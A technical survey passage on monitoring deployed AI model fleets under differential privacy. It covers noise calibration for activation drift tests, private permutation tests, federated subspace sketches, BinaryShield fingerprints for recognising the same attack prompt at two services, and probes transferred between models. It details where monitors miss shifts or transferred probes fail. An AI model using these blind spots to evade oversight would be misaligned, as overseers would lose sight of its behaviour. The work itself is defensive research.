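*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) shows that the standard formula adds more noise than necessary and gives an exact calibration. Here it lowers σ from 10.6 to about 8.1, which raises the figures in the three rows to about 0.43, 1.7 and 6.2. For a single number, Laplace noise is better still. Its standard deviation in the sum is 2.8, and the shift along the probe is almost 18 times that. The calculations below use the standard Gaussian formula unless they mention Laplace noise.

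### Sampling noise

Even without privacy noise, the average of 1,000 users differs from the long-run average because of sampling noise. If users' vectors have a total variance of 1, the maximum for vectors of length 1, the sampling noise has a length of √(1/1,000), or 0.032. Projection roughly preserves lengths, so the sampling noise is about as long in 256 dimensions as in 4,096. The privacy noise is shorter in 256 dimensions only because the instance adds it after projecting, to fewer numbers.

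With one instance, sampling noise has little effect on the projected report. It lowers the figure of 1.0 to 0.95 if activations vary equally in all directions, and to 0.84 in the extreme case where all the variance lies in one direction.

Differences between users can affect a probe more, because it may point along a direction in which users vary a lot. If 90% of the variance lies in 50 directions and the probe follows one of them, users' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the figure of 4.7 falls to 4.4. If all the variance lay along the probe, the figure would fall to 1.5.

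### Common shifts and single-instance shifts

The 200 instances can instead add their noise jointly, so that the fleet-wide sum has the same σ of 10.6 and the analyst sees only the fleet's average over 200,000 users. The table gives the shift divided by the combined standard deviation of privacy and sampling noise, again with 90% of the variance in 50 directions.

| Report | Where the shift of 0.05 occurs | 256 numbers | Probe |
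|---|---|---|---|
| One instance's average | At that instance | 0.95 | 4.4 |
| Fleet's average | At all 200 instances | Over 2,000 | 164 |
| Fleet's average | At one instance only | 0.06 | 0.8 |

A shift shared across the fleet is easy to detect. With 256 numbers, the fleet's average would reveal a shift of about 0.0017 four times out of five. In the earlier example, a pattern of use that doubles from one user in a thousand to two moves the average by at most 0.002, so it would be just detectable in the most favourable case. Projection no longer helps at this scale because the sampling noise (0.0022) is larger than the projected privacy noise (0.0008).

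Averaging across the fleet does not make a shift confined to one instance easier to detect above the privacy noise. If each of that instance's thousand users moves by 0.05, the sum changes by 50, and the privacy noise in the sum is 10.6 whether or not the other 199 instances take part. Including those instances adds the sampling noise of another 199,000 users, which makes the sampling noise in the sum 14 times as large. Even if the alarm sounded, the fleet's average would not show which instance had shifted.

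Separate reports avoid this problem. If each user belongs to only one instance, all 200 instances can publish their own noisy averages and every user still has ε = 0.5. The analyst can then average the reports to look for a common shift. The privacy noise in that average is 14 times as large as with joint noise, but a common shift of 0.05 is still about 190 times the standard deviation of the combined noise. Searching all 200 instances with the Bonferroni correction requires a stricter threshold, at which the probe would catch a shift at a single instance about 82% of the time. Separate reports also reveal more about each customer as a whole, which user-level privacy does not protect.

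### The cost of local privacy

Under local privacy, each report needs noise with the larger σ of 21.2 to hide the replacement of one user's vector with another's. Each number in one instance's average then has noise of 0.67 instead of 0.0106. The shift of 0.05 is therefore 0.07 standard deviations along the probe and practically undetectable in 256 dimensions.

Even with all 200,000 users, a common shift reaches only 0.05 standard deviations in 256 dimensions and 1.1 along the probe. Local privacy with this noise would need 4 million users to match what one instance of 1,000 users achieves when the instance adds the noise.

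Gaussian noise is a poor way to protect a single number. Each user can instead randomly round their probe score to +1 or −1, with probabilities that keep the average correct, and then flip the sign with a probability of 38%. This satisfies local privacy at ε = 0.5 with δ = 0. Once corrected for the flips, one user's report has a standard deviation of about 4.1. A shift along the probe that all instances share is then 5.5 times the noise's standard deviation across the fleet, but only 0.4 times at one instance.

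### Publishing a distance instead of a vector

An instance that already holds its users' activations can compute the distance between their average and the reference, add noise, and publish that one number instead of the average. Adding or removing a user changes the distance by at most 0.001, so Laplace noise of scale 0.002 is enough, however many entries the activations have.

If activations vary equally in all directions, sampling alone produces a distance of about 0.032. With the shift, the distance becomes √(0.032² + 0.05²), or 0.059. The increase is nearly ten standard deviations of the noise, so the shift can be detected across all 4,096 dimensions without a probe. The same shift was not detectable in the noisy vector because that vector needs enough noise to protect the values in every direction, while the distance is a single value.

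A distance gives the operator less information than a vector because it does not show what kind of use has changed. Distances also don't add up across instances as vectors do, so the operator loses most of the ability to detect a small shift that all the instances share.

### Private permutation tests

*Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (Kim and Schrab, 2023) applies the same principle to two windows of data, without an exact reference. Its test, dpMMD, is a permutation test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A simple private version would divide ε among B + 1 values, one for the real windows and one for each of B shuffles, so 2,000 shuffles would make the noise about 2,000 times as strong.

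Kim and Schrab avoid this by publishing only the decision. The test rejects when the real value exceeds a quantile of all the values, so the decision depends on just two quantities, each of which one user can change only slightly. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the statistic T₀ for the real windows and T₁, …, T_B for the shuffled ones.
2. Find Δ, the most that replacing one user's data can change any of these values.
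3. Add independent Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε to every value, including T₀.
4. Compute the usual p-value from the noisy values, and raise an alarm if it is at most the chosen false-alarm rate.

The noise scale given here is for δ = 0, but the full procedure also allows a positive δ. For MMD with a kernel whose largest value is 1, Δ is √2 divided by the size of the smaller window. With 1,000 users in each window and ε = 0.5, the noise scale is 0.0057. This test would easily detect the shift in the earlier example with equal means and different covariances, where the MMD was 0.19. A noisy Fourier sketch from one instance could not reveal that shift.

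Using MMD rather than its square affects how small a shift the test can detect. Many non-private tests use a U-statistic, an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD. Kim and Schrab prove that its Δ is between 4/n and 8/n, where n is the size of the smaller window. With 1,000 users per window, the U-statistic therefore needs noise of scale 0.016 to 0.032. An MMD of 0.1 is far above the noise added to the unsquared statistic, but its square, 0.01, is below the noise added to the U-statistic. Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Private Identity Testing for High-Dimensional Distributions*, identify this kind of sensitivity as the main obstacle to private testing in many dimensions.

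The test needs the raw vectors of both windows in one place. An instance can keep its own reference window, but a fleet-wide version would require an enclave or a protocol that evaluates kernels on hidden data.

### Thresholds that include the noise

Step 3 adds noise to the shuffled values as well as to the real one because a threshold computed without privacy noise is too low. For the probe whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, sampling noise in one instance's average is about 0.0042, so a test at the 5% level that ignored privacy noise would set its threshold at 0.007. With privacy noise of 0.0106 added to the result, the false alarm rate at that threshold is about 27%. The correct threshold is 0.019, still well below the shift of 0.05.

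Test thresholds based on large-sample formulas can also be inaccurate. Mun, Kwak and Kim (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Two-Sample Testing under Local Differential Privacy*, compared three locally private tests on two samples from the same distribution over 500 categories, with ε = 0.1 and 500 to 1,500 people per sample. Two tests took their thresholds from the chi-squared distribution, and their false-alarm rates were clearly wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The third set its threshold by shuffling the noisy reports and kept the correct rate at every sample size tested.

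Shuffling noisy reports works only if every report has the same kind and amount of noise. If a fleet changes ε between the reference window and the current one, the test may detect the change in noise.

Kim and Schrab found a larger error in an older private kernel test, TCS-ME. Given two samples from the same 100-dimensional uniform distribution, it raised a false alarm about half the time instead of the intended 5%. Their own test keeps the correct false-alarm rate even if someone miscalculates Δ, but the privacy guarantee then fails.

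### Sample-size bounds

Theory can show whether a better test would change these results. Narayanan (2022), in *Private High-Dimensional Hypothesis Testing*, studies almost the same problem as the running example: whether the mean of Gaussian vectors in d dimensions has moved from a known reference. Let α be the Mahalanobis length of the shift, which measures it in standard deviations of the data. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of users needed is

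√d/α² + d^(1/3)/(α^(4/3) ε^(2/3)) + 1/(αε).

The first term is the number of samples required without privacy. Narayanan proves that no private test can do better, but the algorithm that reaches this bound is too slow to use. A fast algorithm needs √d/α² + d^(1/4)/(αε) samples.

Publishing a noisy average and testing its length requires many more samples. If activations vary equally in all directions, the privacy term in the sample size grows as d^(3/4)/(αε). At d = 4,096, that is 64 times the privacy term of Narayanan's fast test, apart from constants and logarithms. These growth rates are only a guide here, because the theorem covers shifts of up to half a standard deviation, and under equal variance the shift of 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations. Like the distance calculation, they indicate that most of the sample requirement comes from publishing the vector.

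Kim and Schrab reach a similar conclusion for MMD. With n users in the smaller window, the smallest MMD that their test can reliably detect is proportional to the larger of

1/√n and 1/(nε).

No private test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The privacy term is larger only when ε is below about 1/√n, which is 0.03 for 1,000 users. At ε = 0.5, privacy should therefore add little to the smallest shift an instance can detect with such a test.

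Detecting every kind of change is much harder, with or without privacy. Kim (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy*, considers two unknown densities with smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives they have. The smallest detectable difference between them, as twice the total variation distance, is proportional to the largest of four terms:

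N^(−2s/(4s+d)), (N√ε)^(−2s/(2s+d)), (N^(3/2)ε)^(−2s/(4s+d)), (Nε)^(−1),

where N is the size of the smaller sample. With N = 1,000, ε = 0.5, s = 1 and only four dimensions, the terms are 0.18, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.002. The first is the largest, and it doesn't involve privacy. In 256 dimensions, the first term is 0.95 for 1,000 users and still 0.91 for 200,000. A monitor of activations therefore has to look for particular kinds of change, such as a shift in the mean, because no realistic number of users would let it detect all of them.

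Local privacy changes the rates themselves. Mun and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions by the square root of the summed squared differences. For k categories, the smallest detectable difference is proportional to k^(1/4)/(ε√n), compared with 1/√n without privacy. Detecting the same difference as without privacy takes about √k/ε² times as many users. At ε = 0.5, that is 64 times as many for 256 categories and about 1,000 times as many for a list of 65,000 sparse features from which each user reports one. For smooth densities with s = 1 in four dimensions, halving the smallest detectable difference takes 16 times as many users without privacy and 256 times as many with local privacy.

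A fleet falls between the central and local cases because each instance can protect its own users before reporting. *Federated Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing with Differential Privacy Constraints* (2024) studies this kind of setting, but for a test against a known reference in a simplified Gaussian model.

The running example assumes the reference is known exactly, which makes detection easier than in a real deployment. *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that testing can require more data when neither distribution is known. If the reference is last week's average from the same 1,000 users, with its own noise, the variance of the privacy noise doubles, and the figures of 0.25, 1.0 and 4.7 fall to 0.12, 0.49 and 3.3. Using the average of four earlier releases as the reference raises them to 0.20, 0.79 and 4.2. Kim's bound depends only on the smaller sample,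 so a long reference period cannot make up for a current week with few users.

### Measured power

Kim and Schrab measured power on artificial data and on photographs of celebrities, with 2,000 shuffles per test and 200 repetitions. In the photograph experiment, one sample of 500 showed only women, and the other included some men. The test used every pixel, 116,412 values per photograph, with an ordinary Gaussian kernel. When 60% of the second sample's photographs showed men and ε ranged from 0.45 to 1, dpMMD clearly had the highest power. Two general methods that split the data into parts detected the difference only at the upper end of such ranges, and the version based on the squared MMD had no power there.

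When one sample of 3,000 points came from a uniform distribution and another of the same size came from a slightly uneven one, only dpMMD detected the difference at ε below 1. In both experiments, its power stopped rising with ε once it matched that of the test without privacy.

These results are encouraging for activations, which have far fewer entries than the photographs. But a change from women to men alters much of an image, while a new kind of request from a few users may barely alter the average activation. The privacy guarantee also covers only one photograph, and the collection has about 20 per person.

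Mun and colleagues ran their local tests on much larger shifts. Their two Gaussian distributions, in three to five dimensions, had means one standard deviation apart in every coordinate. They divided each coordinate into four bins, which gave 64 to 1,024 categories. Power fell as ε decreased from 2 to 0.5. In the best method, each user sent one bit per category and flipped each bit with a probability of 44% at ε = 0.5. Adding Laplace noise did worse, partly because it sometimes produces extreme values. With only four categories, it was better for each user to report a single category and sometimes replace it with another.

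### What each choice buys

The final table gives the smallest shift that an instance would detect 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, assuming an exact reference and equal variance in all directions. It starts from an instance with 1,000 users that publishes 256 numbers at ε = 0.5, and changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Smallest shift | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.085 | |
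| 10,000 users | 0.010 | A larger instance, or several pooled together |
| 64 numbers | 0.065 | A typical error of 9% in the shift's length, instead of 4% |
| One known direction | 0.026, or 0.006 with Laplace noise | Shifts in other directions go unnoticed |
| Only the distance from the reference | 0.021 | No direction, and little gain from pooling instances |
| One release every four weeks | 0.044 | Later alarms |
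| ε = 1 | 0.044 | One user can change probabilities by a factor of 2.72 instead of 1.65 |

Adding users helps most, because the detection limit set by privacy noise is inversely proportional to the number of users. This limit grows with only the fourth root of the number of dimensions, so projecting from 256 dimensions to 64 gains little. Once sampling noise dominates, the smallest detectable shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users, and a larger ε hardly helps.

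A longer window lowers the detection limit by an amount that depends on whether the same people return. If the same 1,000 people return every week, combining four weeks adds no users, but the operator publishes a quarter as many results. Under concentrated accounting, each release can then have half the noise for the same total privacy loss over the year, which gives the 0.044 in the table. If the four weeks include 4,000 different people who each contribute once, the limit falls to 0.022 with no change in ε. In both cases, a shift that begins in the fourth week affects only a quarter of the data, so the monitor may not detect it until the next release.

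## Finding patterns shared by several instances

If ten of the fleet's 200 instances raise an alarm in the same week, the alarms may have one cause or ten separate ones. The operator has to compare the instances to find out. Many users' activations may vary in the same direction across instances, for example because of a new topic. Two instances may have received the same rare prompt, such as a new attack. The instances may also run different models, in which case the entries of one model's activations don't correspond to those of another's. These cases need different methods, which differ in what they reveal about users.

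### Directions in which many instances vary

An instance can use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of variation among its users' pooled activations. The first direction is the one in which the vectors vary most, and each later direction is the one in which they vary most while being perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first r directions span a subspace. If most of the variation lies in a few dozen directions, the subspace summarises how the instance's users differ.

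The aggregator can't just add up the directions from 200 instances, because the sign of each direction is arbitrary. One instance may report v and another −v, and the two would cancel. Covariance matrices avoid this problem, but if each activation vector has 4,096 entries, each matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers.

Cha, Chen and Vikalo (2025), in *FedProTIP*, avoid both problems with a random matrix. Let the columns of Uₖ be the main directions of instance k, and let the diagonal matrix Sₖ hold their strengths. The instance draws its own Gaussian matrix Gₖ with c columns and computes

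Bₖ = Uₖ Sₖ Gₖ.

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum B. The random matrices are independent and have mean zero, so products between different instances cancel on average, which leaves

E[BBᵀ] = c · Σₖ Uₖ Sₖ² Uₖᵀ.

The sum on the right is the fleet's covariance matrix, up to scale and apart from the minor directions that the instances left out. The main directions of B therefore approximate those of the fleet. With c = 128, each instance sends about 524,000 numbers, or 2 MB at 32 bits each, instead of 34 MB for a covariance matrix.

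In an example with three coordinates and c = 2, instance A varies only along (1, 0, 0), with strength 3, and draws the random numbers 0.5 and −1.2. Instance B varies only along (0.8, 0.6, 0), with strength 2, and draws 0.9 and 0.4.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instance A | (1.5, 0, 0) | (−3.6, 0, 0) |
| Instance B | (1.44, 1.08, 0) | (0.64, 0.48, 0) |
| Sum | (2.94, 1.08, 0) | (−2.96, 0.48, 0) |

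Both columns of the sum lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, so the aggregator learns that the instances vary only in that plane. It can't tell which line in the plane belongs to which instance. If it saw A's sketch alone, it would know A's direction exactly, because both of its columns are multiples of (1, 0, 0). The random matrix makes the summation work but doesn't hide A's direction, so the secrecy depends on secure aggregation.

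One instance with very varied users can dominate the sum, so a direction that is strong in the total may not be shared by many instances. To find shared directions, an operator could have the instances leave out the strengths and send only UₖGₖ. The value of BBᵀ/c along a direction then estimates how many instances have that direction in their subspace, from 1 to 200. With 128 columns, the estimate is rough. If each instance contributes 50 directions and the unshared ones spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a standard result on random matrices implies that a direction must be shared by more than about 16 instances to stand out.

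Cha and colleagues built their method for a different purpose, continual learning. Several clients train one image classifier on a series of tasks. They keep each update perpendicular to the subspaces that earlier tasks used, so that the classifier does not forget those tasks. To classify a new image, the system guesses which task it belongs to by measuring how much of the image's activation falls into each task's subspace.

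In the test of the random sketch, five clients trained a small network on ten tasks of ten image classes each. When the sketch had as many columns as each layer had entries, a client sent 366.9 MB per task, and the network classified 85.76% of images correctly given the right task label. With 128 columns, traffic fell to 16.1 MB, and accuracy was 85.60% even when the system had to guess the task. With 64 columns, accuracy dropped to 75.36% when the system had to guess the task but stayed at 85.42% with the right label. The narrower sketch had therefore mainly damaged the system's ability to recognise tasks. This ability is the part most relevant to monitoring, which would also involve matching new activations to known patterns.

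Recognition also gets harder as the number of patterns grows. In a test with 20 tasks on artistic pictures, the system identified the last task only 41% of the time. That test used the default version, in which clients send their directions without a random matrix, so the server can see which client sent which directions. The default needs less than 10 MB per task. For clients that want more privacy, Cha and colleagues offer the sketch, which uses the random matrix. They do not claim differential privacy for either version.

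One step in their procedure would suit a monitor well. Before computing its directions, each client removes the part of every activation that earlier subspaces already explain:

ã = a − ΦΦᵀa,

where the columns of Φ are the known directions. If Φ came from a reference month, the fleet's sketch of ã would contain only variation that is new since then. Nobody appears to have tried this on the activations of a language model.

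### What a subspace reveals about individuals

A handful of directions may look too general to expose anyone, but directions computed from few people fit those people unusually well. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* measures this effect. The study describes each of 261 blood donors by 16,500 numbers on gene activity and computes ten main directions across simulated sites. The attack is the membership test described earlier, which looks for an unusually small residual

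ρ(x) = ‖(x − x̄) − (x − x̄)VVᵀ‖,

where x is the donor's record, x̄ the average record and V the matrix of directions. The table gives the attack's AUC over 30 random splits into members and non-members.

| What the attacker sees | AUC |
|---|---|
| Each donor's position along the directions | 1.000 |
| Each site's own directions | 0.906 |
| Only the merged directions of all sites | 0.609 |

Smaller sites exposed their donors much more. When the attacker could see the directions of single sites, the AUC was 0.98 for sites with 20 donors and 0.61 for sites with 130. An instance with 1,000 users should expose each user less, if it also reports only ten directions. However, reporting more directions allows a closer fit to individuals, and pooled activations may behave differently from gene data. The attacker also needs the target's record, which for a fleet means knowing or guessing a user's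 pooled activation.

The figure of 0.609 comes from a single attack and is not an upper limit. The study also simulated secure aggregation instead of running it, and the merge it describes doesn't quite fit such a protocol. The algorithm stacks the sites' matrices, but secure aggregation can only add them, and the arbitrary signs would make the sum unreliable. A random sketch like that of Cha and colleagues would solve this and should produce nearly the same merged directions.

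Merged directions can also carry information that nobody meant to collect. A classifier used donors' positions along them to predict self-reported ancestry with an AUC of 0.81 and sex with 0.65. The directions alone don't disclose anyone's ancestry, because computing a donor's position requires that donor's record, but they show an observer which traits separate the people in the data. In a fleet, the strongest directions might separate languages, professions or employers.

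The study also found that if each site centres its data by subtracting its own average, differences between sites disappear from the analysis. With two sites, one of which had 90% patients, the main disease direction separated patients from healthy donors with an AUC of 0.861 when each site subtracted its own average, and 0.957 when both subtracted the common average. Instances should likewise subtract one fleet-wide reference average, which they can compute by secure aggregation.

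### Adding noise to the directions

Added noise limits attacks on directions as it does attacks on sums. The simplest private method, which Dwork, Talwar, Thakurta and Zhang analysed in 2014, adds noise to the covariance matrix before computing its directions. Each instance subtracts the reference average from its users' vectors and clips them to length 1. The fleet then computes

C = Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ

over all users. Adding or removing a user changes C by at most 1, measured as the square root of the summed squared entries. At ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, every distinct entry of C therefore needs Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10.6, the same as for a sum of vectors.

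The noise forms a random matrix with main directions of its own. A real direction stands out only if the users' squared activations along it add up to more than about

10.6 × √4,096 ≈ 680.

Suppose again that the total variance is 1 per user and that 50 directions share 90% of it equally. Across 200,000 users, the variance along each of these directions adds up to 3,600, and the fleet can publish the directions with an error of about 11 degrees. At one instance with 1,000 users, the sum is only 18 per direction, and the noise hides every direction.

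The noise hides rare patterns even across the fleet. If 400 of the 200,000 users show an unusual pattern, they contribute at most 400 along its direction, which is below the detection threshold of 680. Projecting the activations to 256 dimensions first would lower the threshold to about 170, so the pattern might become visible if its direction is well separated from those in which all users vary.

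The noisy power method, which Hardt and Price analysed in 2014, reduces the amount of data each instance sends. It starts with a random matrix Q that has one column for each direction sought. In every round, each instance multiplies its own part of C by Q, and the aggregator receives the noisy sum. The aggregator makes the columns perpendicular, scales them to length 1 and sends them back as the new Q. Repeated multiplication turns the columns towards the strongest directions. For 50 directions, an instance sends about 205,000 numbers per round instead of 8.4 million. The rounds share one privacy budget, so each of four rounds needs twice as much noise as a single round would.

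On the donors' data, the noisy power method failed at every meaningful privacy level. According to the immune-data study, private methods need roughly as many people as there are entries in each record, and it had only a few hundred people for 16,500 entries. The fleet has 200,000 users for 4,096 entries, but a single instance has only 1,000 users. Restricting the search to a known set of genes recovered the disease direction, but only because that set was already public. A probe similarly needs much less data, but someone has to know what to look for.

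Instances could also add noise to a random sketch. FOT, an earlier method that Cha and colleagues compare with theirs, multiplies each activation by its own random vector and adds up the results. This mixes individual users' activations, so the bound by Lev and colleagues would apply once the instances add noise. The bound doesn't apply to the sketch by Cha and colleagues, in which each instance first computes its directions and then mixes them. One user can change these directions abruptly, for example when two directions are almost equally strong.

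### Recognising the same attack at two services

User-level privacy rules out reliably reporting a single prompt that turns up at two services, because the report would depend on one or two people's data, which must stay hidden. Suppose a system with ε = 0.5 reports a match by mistake 0.1% of the time. Each additional user who sends the prompt can raise the probability of a report by a factor of at most 1.65, so at least 14 users would have to send it before any method could report it 80% of the time. An operator who wants to recognise an attack from its first appearance has to accept weaker protection for the prompts involved.

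BinaryShield takes this course for prompts that a service's defences have already flagged. Gill and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders, so that a request to transfer money from John Smith's account mentions only a person and an account.
2. A text-embedding model turns the remaining text into a vector.
3. The service keeps only the sign of each entry, as a 1 or a 0.
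4. It flips each bit at random with a fixed probability.
5. It sends the result, called a fingerprint, to the other services. They compare it with fingerprints of their own logged prompts and report back only how many matched.

The fingerprint is sent with unprotected details such as the region and the tools the model used. Gill and colleagues had no public data on these details and tested only the part that comes from the prompt.

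A parameter α sets the noise in the fourth step. The service keeps each bit with probability

p = e^α/(e^α + 1)

and flips it otherwise. At α = 2, the main setting in the experiments, the service flips 11.9% of the bits. If two services fingerprint the same prompt independently, a given bit differs when exactly one of them has flipped it, which has a probability of 21%. Two fingerprints of 768 bits then differ in about 161 places, whereas unrelated random fingerprints differ in about 384. In one of the tests, the best threshold for declaring a match was 276.

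In the harder tests, which used attacks paraphrased by GPT-4o, BinaryShield reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.94. SimHash, an older method whose fingerprints reflect a text's words more than its meaning, reached 0.77. The scores were closer, at 0.99 and 0.96, when only 20 words were replaced by synonyms. BinaryShield's advantage therefore lies in recognising thoroughly reworded attacks.

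These scores come from a test set in which half the pairs were real matches. At a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.95, about 8% of the unrelated pairs counted as matches. In a log of 100,000 ordinary prompts, the same error rate would produce about 8,000 false matches for each fingerprint received. A service would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more real attacks.

Gill and colleagues also ran a search test closer to that situation. They mixed paraphrased attacks with real chatbot conversations in a log of 100,000 entries, then searched for each paraphrase using the fingerprint of the original attack. The right entry came first in 79.2% of searches and among the first five in 92.9%, compared with 85.3% and 96.5% for full embeddings without noise. Searching for 968 attacks took 0.38 seconds with fingerprints and 14.5 seconds with embeddings. Gill and colleagues present this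 as enterprise scale, but it is a simulation in which every attack had a counterpart in the log. In a real service, there is often no counterpart to find, and a ranked list doesn't show whether its first entry is a match.

### How private the fingerprints are

The parameter α limits the privacy loss from each bit, but a different prompt can change all the bits. In the worst case the losses add up, so a fingerprint of 1,024 bits at α = 1 has a total ε of 1,024. The paraphrase test used 768 bits at α = 2, for a total of 1,536. For the search test, the reported storage implies 3,072 bits, for a total of 6,144. Gill and colleagues describe the noise as a strong formal limit on the privacy loss of each fingerprint, but that description is accurate only for single bits.

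The table shows how often the right entry ranked first among the 50,000 in a log, and the worst-case total for 3,072 bits. With full embeddings, the right entry ranked first 86% of the time.

| α per bit | Bits flipped | Total ε | Right entry first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 307 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 2,304 | 14% |
| 1 | 27% | 3,072 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 4,608 | 73% |

Concentrated accounting, a more careful analysis, lowers the total at α = 0.1 from 307 to about 45 if δ may be one in a million. That is still far too high, and the fingerprints no longer detect anything at that setting. None of the settings that worked in these tests gives a useful guarantee for a whole prompt.

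Attacks might still be difficult in practice, but Gill and colleagues did not test whether prompts could be reconstructed. As with projected activations, the most direct attack would be to run candidate prompts through the embedding model and compare the results with the fingerprint. With 768 bits at α = 2, the right prompt differs from its fingerprint in about 92 places and an unrelated one in about 384. The services recognise attacks by the same comparison, so their success rate indicates how well an attacker with a good list of candidates would do. Searching with a paraphrase succeeded 79.2% of the time, and searching with the exact wording should succeed more often.

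Redaction therefore protects innocent users more than any other step, because even a successful match then yields a text without names. But the redaction software can miss personal details, and it leaves the subject of the prompt intact. Restricting the system to flagged prompts also helps, although defences sometimes flag harmless ones.

The fingerprints come from a text-embedding model, not the served model's activations, so services with different models can compare them if they share an embedding model. For the same reason, the fingerprints cannot show whether the attack worked, or whether two differently worded prompts put a model into a similar state. Instances with a common model could run the same steps on pooled activations, but they would first have to subtract a reference average, because entries that are nearly always positive would give every prompt the same bits. Different system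 prompts could also shift the activations and prevent matches.

### Instances that run different models

A fleet may combine a large model on its servers with a small one on phones. Their activations can have 4,096 and 2,048 entries, and even models of equal width use unrelated coordinates. Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, replace the coordinates with comparisons. All instances run the same fixed set of texts, called anchors, through their own models. They then describe each new activation h(x) by its angles to the activations of the anchors:

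θᵢ(x) = arccos( h(x)·h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖) ), for i = 1, …, k.

With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers, and the i-th number always corresponds to the same anchor text. Rotating or rescaling a model's coordinates doesn't change the angles between texts. The method works to the extent that different models place the same texts at similar angles, for example if they all place a question about income tax close to an anchor about accounting and far from one about poetry.

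Bakker and Louizos tested this by training a probe on one model's angles and applying it unchanged to another model, the target. The target model only has to process the anchors once, and nobody has to label its data. When several source models were available, they chose the probe that had worked best on the other source models. The table compares the AUC of the transferred probe with that of a probe trained on the target model's own angles, both averaged over target models.

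| What the probe predicts | Model's own probe | Borrowed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to an exam question (MMLU) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer to a misleading question (TruthfulQA) | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution to a maths problem (MATH) | 0.818 | 0.780 |

By contrast, an ordinary probe, which reads the activations directly, performed no better than chance when Bakker and Louizos moved it between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations of the same length.

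Some probes failed when applied to a model they weren't trained on. On TruthfulQA, every probe borrowed from another model scored close to chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model did well. On maths problems, borrowed probes scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while one trained on the model itself reached 0.785. Both models contained the information, but not in the part of the activations that the borrowed probes measured. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in the maths test that routes each token through a selection of its parts, which might explain the failure, but it differs from the others in too many ways to be sure.

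How well a probe transfers also depends on model size. On exam questions, a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, almost as well as the large model's own probe at 0.960. A probe from the large model scored close to chance on the small one, which is discouraging for operators who want to reuse server probes on small models on phones. The scores for unsafe replies also fell for newer models outside the original group, to 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B on BeaverTails. That estimate is very uncertain, because the newer models gave unsafe replies to only 1% to 5% of prompts, or roughly two to ten of the 200 in a test set.

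A probe borrowed from another model still produces scores when it fails, so an operator needs some labelled examples from the new model to recognise the failure. A threshold set on one model may also fail on another, as it can after an update. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses when they allowed only 10% false alarms.

A shift test across different models would also have to account for differences between the models. Two models give somewhat different angles for the same texts, so their averages would differ even if their users behaved identically. Each instance could instead subtract its own reference average and report how its angles have changed. If chemistry questions became more common at two instances, both should report movement toward the anchors about chemistry. The aggregator could add up these changes or look for common directions among them. For 300 angles, a covariance matrix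 has only 45,150 distinct numbers. This approach is an extrapolation from probes, because Bakker and Louizos did not test for distribution shift.

The choice of anchors limits what such a monitor can detect. In a layer of 4,096 entries, 300 anchors span at most 300 dimensions, and a small shift perpendicular to all of them hardly changes the angles between the activations and the anchors. Bakker and Louizos saw a related effect when both the model and the data changed. Probes scored 0.651 when transferred from the curated prompts of BeaverTails to the real conversations of Toxic-chat, and 0.796 in the other direction. The real conversations also lay further from the nearest anchor.

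Anchors are useful even when all instances run the same model, because an update changes the coordinates. In a test on two Qwen models, probes based on angles to anchors across all layers kept their accuracy after fine-tuning better than ordinary probes did. An operator could therefore use these angles to compare activations from before and after an update, at least for similar fine-tuning.

### What anchor angles give away

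Bakker and Louizos did not examine privacy in their main experiments, but the geometry suggests that the angles need as much protection as a projection does. The cosine of each angle is a weighted sum of the activation's entries divided by the activation's length, and anyone who has the model and the anchors knows the weights. For one layer of 4,096 entries, 4,096 linearly independent anchors would determine the activation's direction exactly. With only 300 anchors, or with all layers combined, the angles do not determine the activation, but an attacker can still match candidate prompts against them.

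The angles are also easier to interpret than a random projection. Without further computation, an analyst can see that a small angle to an anchor about dismissal letters suggests a conversation about dismissing someone. Because the angles are portable between models, there is another risk: an attacker may not need the instance's model. They could train a probe for a sensitive subject on any open model and apply it to the reported angles. Every successful transfer in the table is evidence that outsiders could learn something this way.

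Keeping the anchors secret would probably help only a little. In one experiment, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which in the second model and tried to match them using only the distances between anchors. They correctly matched 20.7% of the anchors, compared with 0.16% by chance, and probes kept more than 90% of their original AUC with this partial matching. An aggregator that receives only users' angles would not have those distances, but it could compute which angles tend to rise and fall together, which may reveal similar information. Every instance would also need the secret anchors.

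Each instance can still protect users' data by subtracting the reference angles, clipping each user's vector of differences, and adding noise to the sum as it would for a projected activation. With 300 numbers instead of 256, the noise vector is about 8% longer. The privacy guarantee holds even if the attacker has the served model, another model or the complete list of anchors. The anchors should be public texts rather than customers' prompts, since every instance receives them.

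## Monitoring text labels and summaries instead of activations

Text labels avoid the problem of matching coordinates between models, because "legal advice" means the same thing whichever model gave it. A language model reads each conversation inside the protected environment, and only its labels or summaries leave. Microsoft and Anthropic both analyse live traffic this way. The weak point is privacy, because these systems mostly rely on telling a model to leave out personal details, and planted conversations can defeat these instructions. Urania, a research system with a formal privacy guarantee, loses most of the topics at its strictest setting.

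### One record per session

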